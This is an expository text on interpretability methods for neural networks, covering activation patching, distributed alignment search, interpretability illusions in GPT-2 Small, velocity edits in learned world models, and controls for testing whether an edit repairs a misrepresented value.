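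In both cases, dividing the number of repaired answers by the success rate gives 60, the correct number of misrepresentations. The calculation assumes that edits never repair an answer after a decoding error, and that they work as well on misrepresented states as on the control sums. The second assumption is more plausible if the control sums resemble the failures, for example by also having a borderline carry.

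Almost any disturbance may flip an answer when the network's two best options have nearly equal scores. Harding therefore suggests comparing the repair with random edits that move the activation by the same distance. This control is fairly easy to pass, since a random direction among thousands will mostly miss whatever the later layers use. A harder control is an edit of the same size towards 8, which should make the network print 805. If the network prints 605 instead, the repair had little to do with the value the researchers chose.

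As in Harding's definition, researchers also need to check that the edit does not change other readings, such as those of the tens digit and the two numbers being added.

### Copying a value from another input

Researchers can replace the value with one that the network produced for another input, instead of building a new one from a probe's weights. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with landmarks. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

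Copying a whole activation transfers much more than one property. For example, 402 + 203 and 347 + 258 both equal 605, so the first sum could serve as a donor for the hundreds digit of the second. But the donor's whole activation at the equals sign might carry the complete answer. If the network then printed 605, we would learn little about the hundreds digit in particular.

Researchers can therefore copy only part of the activation. For a single direction v, a vector of length 1, the edit is

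h′ = h + (v·h_donor − v·h) v

This edit replaces the activation's component along v with the donor's and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. If the two components are already equal, the edit does nothing.

The earlier task with two pairs of pictures is a good test for such an edit. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Let a = 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they differ, and define b the same way for the faces. Suppose one unit in a hypothetical network holds a + b and another holds a − b.

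Both pairs match in the input to be edited, so its two units hold (2, 0). Neither pair matches in the donor, so its units hold (0, 0). The answer is yes for both inputs. Copying the first unit from the donor reproduces the donor's whole state, and copying the second changes nothing. But copying along the direction (1, −1)/√2 gives (1, 1), which means a = 1 and b = 0. The shapes then match and the faces differ, so the network should answer no. If it does, the edit can't have worked by carrying over the donor's answer, which was yes.

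Such directions aren't labelled in real networks. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network that had learned this task. Researchers could not find the two comparisons in any set of individual units, but found them after rotating the activation's axes, much as the direction (1, −1) separates b from a in the example.

Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which part of the activation to copy. Researchers begin with an algorithm, such as "compare the shapes, compare the faces, compare the results", and use it to work out what the answer should be after each swap. DAS makes the swaps in the network and adjusts the subspace, a set of directions, to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual score is the share of swaps on which the two agree.

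Ordinary probe training doesn't use the later layers, but DAS does, because it evaluates a subspace by the answers those layers produce. Suppose a network treats two different faces as the same and answers wrongly. Researchers could replace its face comparison with one from an input whose faces the network correctly treats as different. If this change alone corrects the answer, that is good evidence that the network had misrepresented the faces. In that case, a separate probe that had read "different" on the original input was reading something other than the value the network used to answer.

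### Donors can be wrong too

Harding objects that copying relies on knowing that the donor's state is accurate. Researchers want to find out what would have happened if the network had represented the property correctly. They test what happens when they give it the state it had for a different input, which may not be the same. They must also assume that the donor's state represents every other property in the same way as the state they edit. She accepts that both assumptions may be plausible, especially when the network answers correctly for the donor, but the inputs don't guarantee either.

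In the earlier example, the network always swaps 5 and 6, so if researchers choose donors whose true hundreds digit is 6, every donor's state holds a 5. They would copy a 5 into a state that already holds one, see no improvement, and might wrongly conclude that the probe had misread a correct value.

Choosing only donors that the network answers correctly would exclude these cases, but a correct answer does not prove that the donor's state was correct, because a later layer may have corrected an error in it. Using many different donors helps when the network's mistakes are scattered, but less when they are consistent, because all the donors may then share the same fault.

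Harding also worries that suitable donors are scarce outside simple tasks. It is easy to change "he" to "she" and leave the rest of a sentence alone, but few pairs of natural sentences differ in only one property.

### Changing a velocity in a learned world model

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran many of these controls together. They trained small networks to predict the motion of two discs that can collide in a flat arena. Each network updates a state of 192 numbers at every step. Liu and Chen wanted to change a disc's velocity inside this state once, let the network run for 12 steps without further input, and compare its predictions with an exact simulation.

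They first showed the network the changed velocity in its ordinary input, and it predicted the new motion well. If it had failed even from the state it computed for that input, an edited state couldn't be expected to work. They then collected 1,024 differences between the network's states with and without a velocity change, and found the directions that accounted for most of them. A linear formula used the current motion and the requested change to calculate how far to move the state along each direction.

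One or two directions were not enough, but four were. The researchers then kept the procedure unchanged and tested it on three newly trained networks. When the discs did not collide, the edit succeeded in 87%, 100% and 71% of cases, and when they did collide, in 91%, 92% and 97%. The 71% fell short of the standard they had set in advance, but they had required only two of the three networks to pass.

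Random edits of equal size failed in all three networks. The checks with no edit, an edit to the wrong disc, and an edit at the wrong time also gave the expected results. The effect therefore depended on the specific change the researchers requested.

Liu and Chen got a very different result when they changed a disc's position instead. The intended edit met the basic standard for accurate predictions in all three networks, but so did a random edit of equal size and no edit at all. The standard was evidently too loose to detect position changes this small. The intended edit also failed the wrong-disc check in every network. Without the controls, the position edits would have looked like a complete success. Liu and Chen rightly don't conclude that the networks lack information about position.

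The velocity edits also spread quickly to other directions. Liu and Chen estimate that after one step, less than 3% of an edit's influence remained in the four directions it had originally changed. A probe that read only those four could soon miss the new velocity, even while the network's predictions reflected it.

### Edits that open an unused route

An edit can produce the right answer without changing the value that the network was using. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units and its output are

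h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit is called disconnected because it follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it could change the output but is always zero. Only the third seems to carry the value.

Next, we copy the value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with an input of 6 into a run with an input of 5. The state changes from (5, 0, 5) to (5.5, 0.5, 5), and the output is 2 × 0.5 + 5 = 6. The third unit still holds 5 because the direction leaves it out. The output changed because the edit switched on the dormant unit, using the difference between the two inputs in the disconnected unit.

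This could make a decoding error look like a misrepresentation. Suppose the true value is 6 and the state is (5, 0, 6). A probe that adds the first two units reads 5, but the network uses the 6 in the third unit. A later fault then subtracts 1, so the network outputs 5. Correcting the probe's reading changes the state to (5.5, 0.5, 6), which adds 1 to the output and makes it 1 + 6 − 1 = 6. The edit corrects the output even though the original state represented the value correctly and the fault occurred later in the network.

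Makelov and colleagues found something similar in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence that names Mary and John, then says that John gave a bottle of milk to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model detects the repeated name and passes on whether that name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this signal both in the activation that layer 8 passes on and inside that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which earlier work had found contributed little to the task.

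They copied the signal between sentences with the names in opposite order and measured how much this reduced the logit margin between the right name and the repeated one. A 100% reduction makes the two logits equal, and a larger reduction makes the repeated name's logit higher.

| What they copied | Reduction in the margin | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP state | −8% | 0% |
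| The direction learned in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction learned in the activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the value along one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although copying the entire state slightly strengthened the original preference. The MLP compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lay in these dimensions eliminated most of the effect. In a similar check, the direction learned in the activation kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine representation of the signal.

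Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, disagree. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the method may reject correct explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces, though they think the examples have helped the field.

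The tiny network gives some support to their first point. The part of (1, 1, 0) that affects the output lies along (0, 2, 1), and copying along that direction alone still changes the output from 5 to 6. By the check used on GPT-2, this is evidence against an illusion. In a footnote, Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this example are artificial, because the axes can be rotated so that the "illusory" direction replaces the third unit.

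The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. The learned direction might be one of a real pair in the MLP that both carry the signal and normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, because they expect to find such directions in every MLP between two parts of a network that communicate a property.

### When a part does more than the whole

In both places in GPT-2, copying the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state that contained it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. When the change between two states is small, the effects of copying it separately along each perpendicular direction add up to the effect of copying the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions have a combined effect in the opposite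 direction on the output.

In the tiny network, the whole change from 5 to 6 raises the output by 1. Copying along (1, 1, 0) raises it by 1, copying along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 1, and copying the third unit raises it by 1, so the three effects add up to that of the whole change. A method that selects for the largest effect will favour directions that leave out components with the opposite effect.

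Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state copying at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, in six small language models on a range of tasks. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one film review, they replaced the layer 10 state at a verb with the state from a review with the opposite opinion. Copying the whole state moved the model's verdict 9% as far as replacing the entire review did, and copying only the direction DAS had learned moved it 86% as far.

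Much of the excess came through attention, which lets a network draw information from other token positions. Unlike the ordinary state, the learned direction made the last word draw more heavily on the edited verb. When the researchers held attention fixed, nearly all of the excess in this example disappeared.

Copying the whole vector at the last activation before the output must have exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS usually exceeded this effect, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3.0 depending on the model, mostly because it was trained to make the donor's answer as likely as possible. The researchers instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the input. With no other change, its effect was typically within 3% of that target.

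The excess usually remained when the learned directions were tested on new examples. A held-out test can detect a direction that depends on particular training examples, but not one that shifts every input too far in the same way.

In the replacement test, researchers should therefore also copy the whole state from a suitable donor. If copying the whole state doesn't repair the answer but a learned edit does, the edit may be supplying an effect that the network doesn't ordinarily produce at that layer. But the copy may instead have failed because the whole state also carries something harmful that the learned edit leaves out.

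Tanyel and Ayvaz, Makelov and colleagues, and Liu and Chen all replaced a network's value with a different one. None of them started from false readings and counted how many wrong answers the corrected values fixed. The sums that Sun and colleagues collected would suit such an experiment, because Gemma 2 2B gets about half of them wrong and the true digits are known. Researchers could correct the digit at each layer in turn and compare how many answers this fixes with how many are fixed by random edits, edits to another digit, and copies of whole states.

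### States the network never produces

As with removal, an edited activation may be unlike any that the later layers received in training. In the tiny network, the second unit is always zero until the edit sets it to 0.5. The edit's effect on the output shows what the network can do with such a state, but not what it does with its ordinary states. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues showing that edits can push states outside their usual range and activate hidden pathways.

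Harding notes that strange effects can build up as an edited activation passes through more layers, and that backup mechanisms can undo the effect of a good edit. She suggests looking at the model's predictions layer by layer instead of only at its final answer. If the correct digit appears in the next layer and then disappears, a backup mechanism is a more likely explanation than an unused direction.

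An activation copied whole from another input is a vector the network can produce, but it may not fit with the vectors at the other positions, which still come from the original input. In Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the states of an adjective and a verb between film reviews. At two layers, this moved the verdict about 20% further than replacing the entire review.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

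DAS searches only for linear subspaces, but a network may store a value in some other form. Researchers could allow for this by passing the activation through a reversible function, replacing one entry of the result and converting it back. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on this function. According to Geiger and colleagues' summary, the theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that it is large enough to hold the algorithm, and that its layers lose almost no information.

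A mapping can supply a value that a system never computes, as a circuit described by Geiger and colleagues shows. The circuit solves the task with two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, but it stores only the final answer and whether the shapes match. A mapping can still derive whether the faces match, because they match exactly when the two stored values agree.

Suppose both pairs match but the circuit wrongly stores the answer no. The mapping then falsely implies that the faces differ. To correct the implied value without changing the shapes, researchers must change the stored answer to yes, which repairs the output. The replacement test would indicate that the circuit had misrepresented the faces, although the circuit never compared them separately from working out the answer. A linear mapping could not produce this result, because no weighted sum with a cut-off can compute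 whether two yes-or-no values agree.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss values that the network stores in another form, but if they lift that restriction, they have no principled way to trade a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

This is the problem of probe capacity again, but in the edit rather than the probe. Using only linear mappings doesn't entirely remove it. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Sutter and colleagues found cases where edits through a linear mapping matched the algorithm more often than the unedited network gave the right answer, and suggested that the mapping itself may have learned the task. Such an edit could correct an answer by computing the sum itself, much as a probe trained on true digits can correct the network's mistakes.

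Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that a mapping can fit to it, because the mapping lets researchers control the network's output. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well, because they doubt that a mapping would predict the network's behaviour on new inputs if it doesn't reflect how the network works.

Researchers could also use a control task, training the same kind of mapping to make the network follow a made-up rule, such as one that assigns a random hundreds digit to each pair of leading digits. If edits through that mapping control the answers as well as edits based on real addition do, a repaired sum is little evidence that the network had represented the wrong digit.
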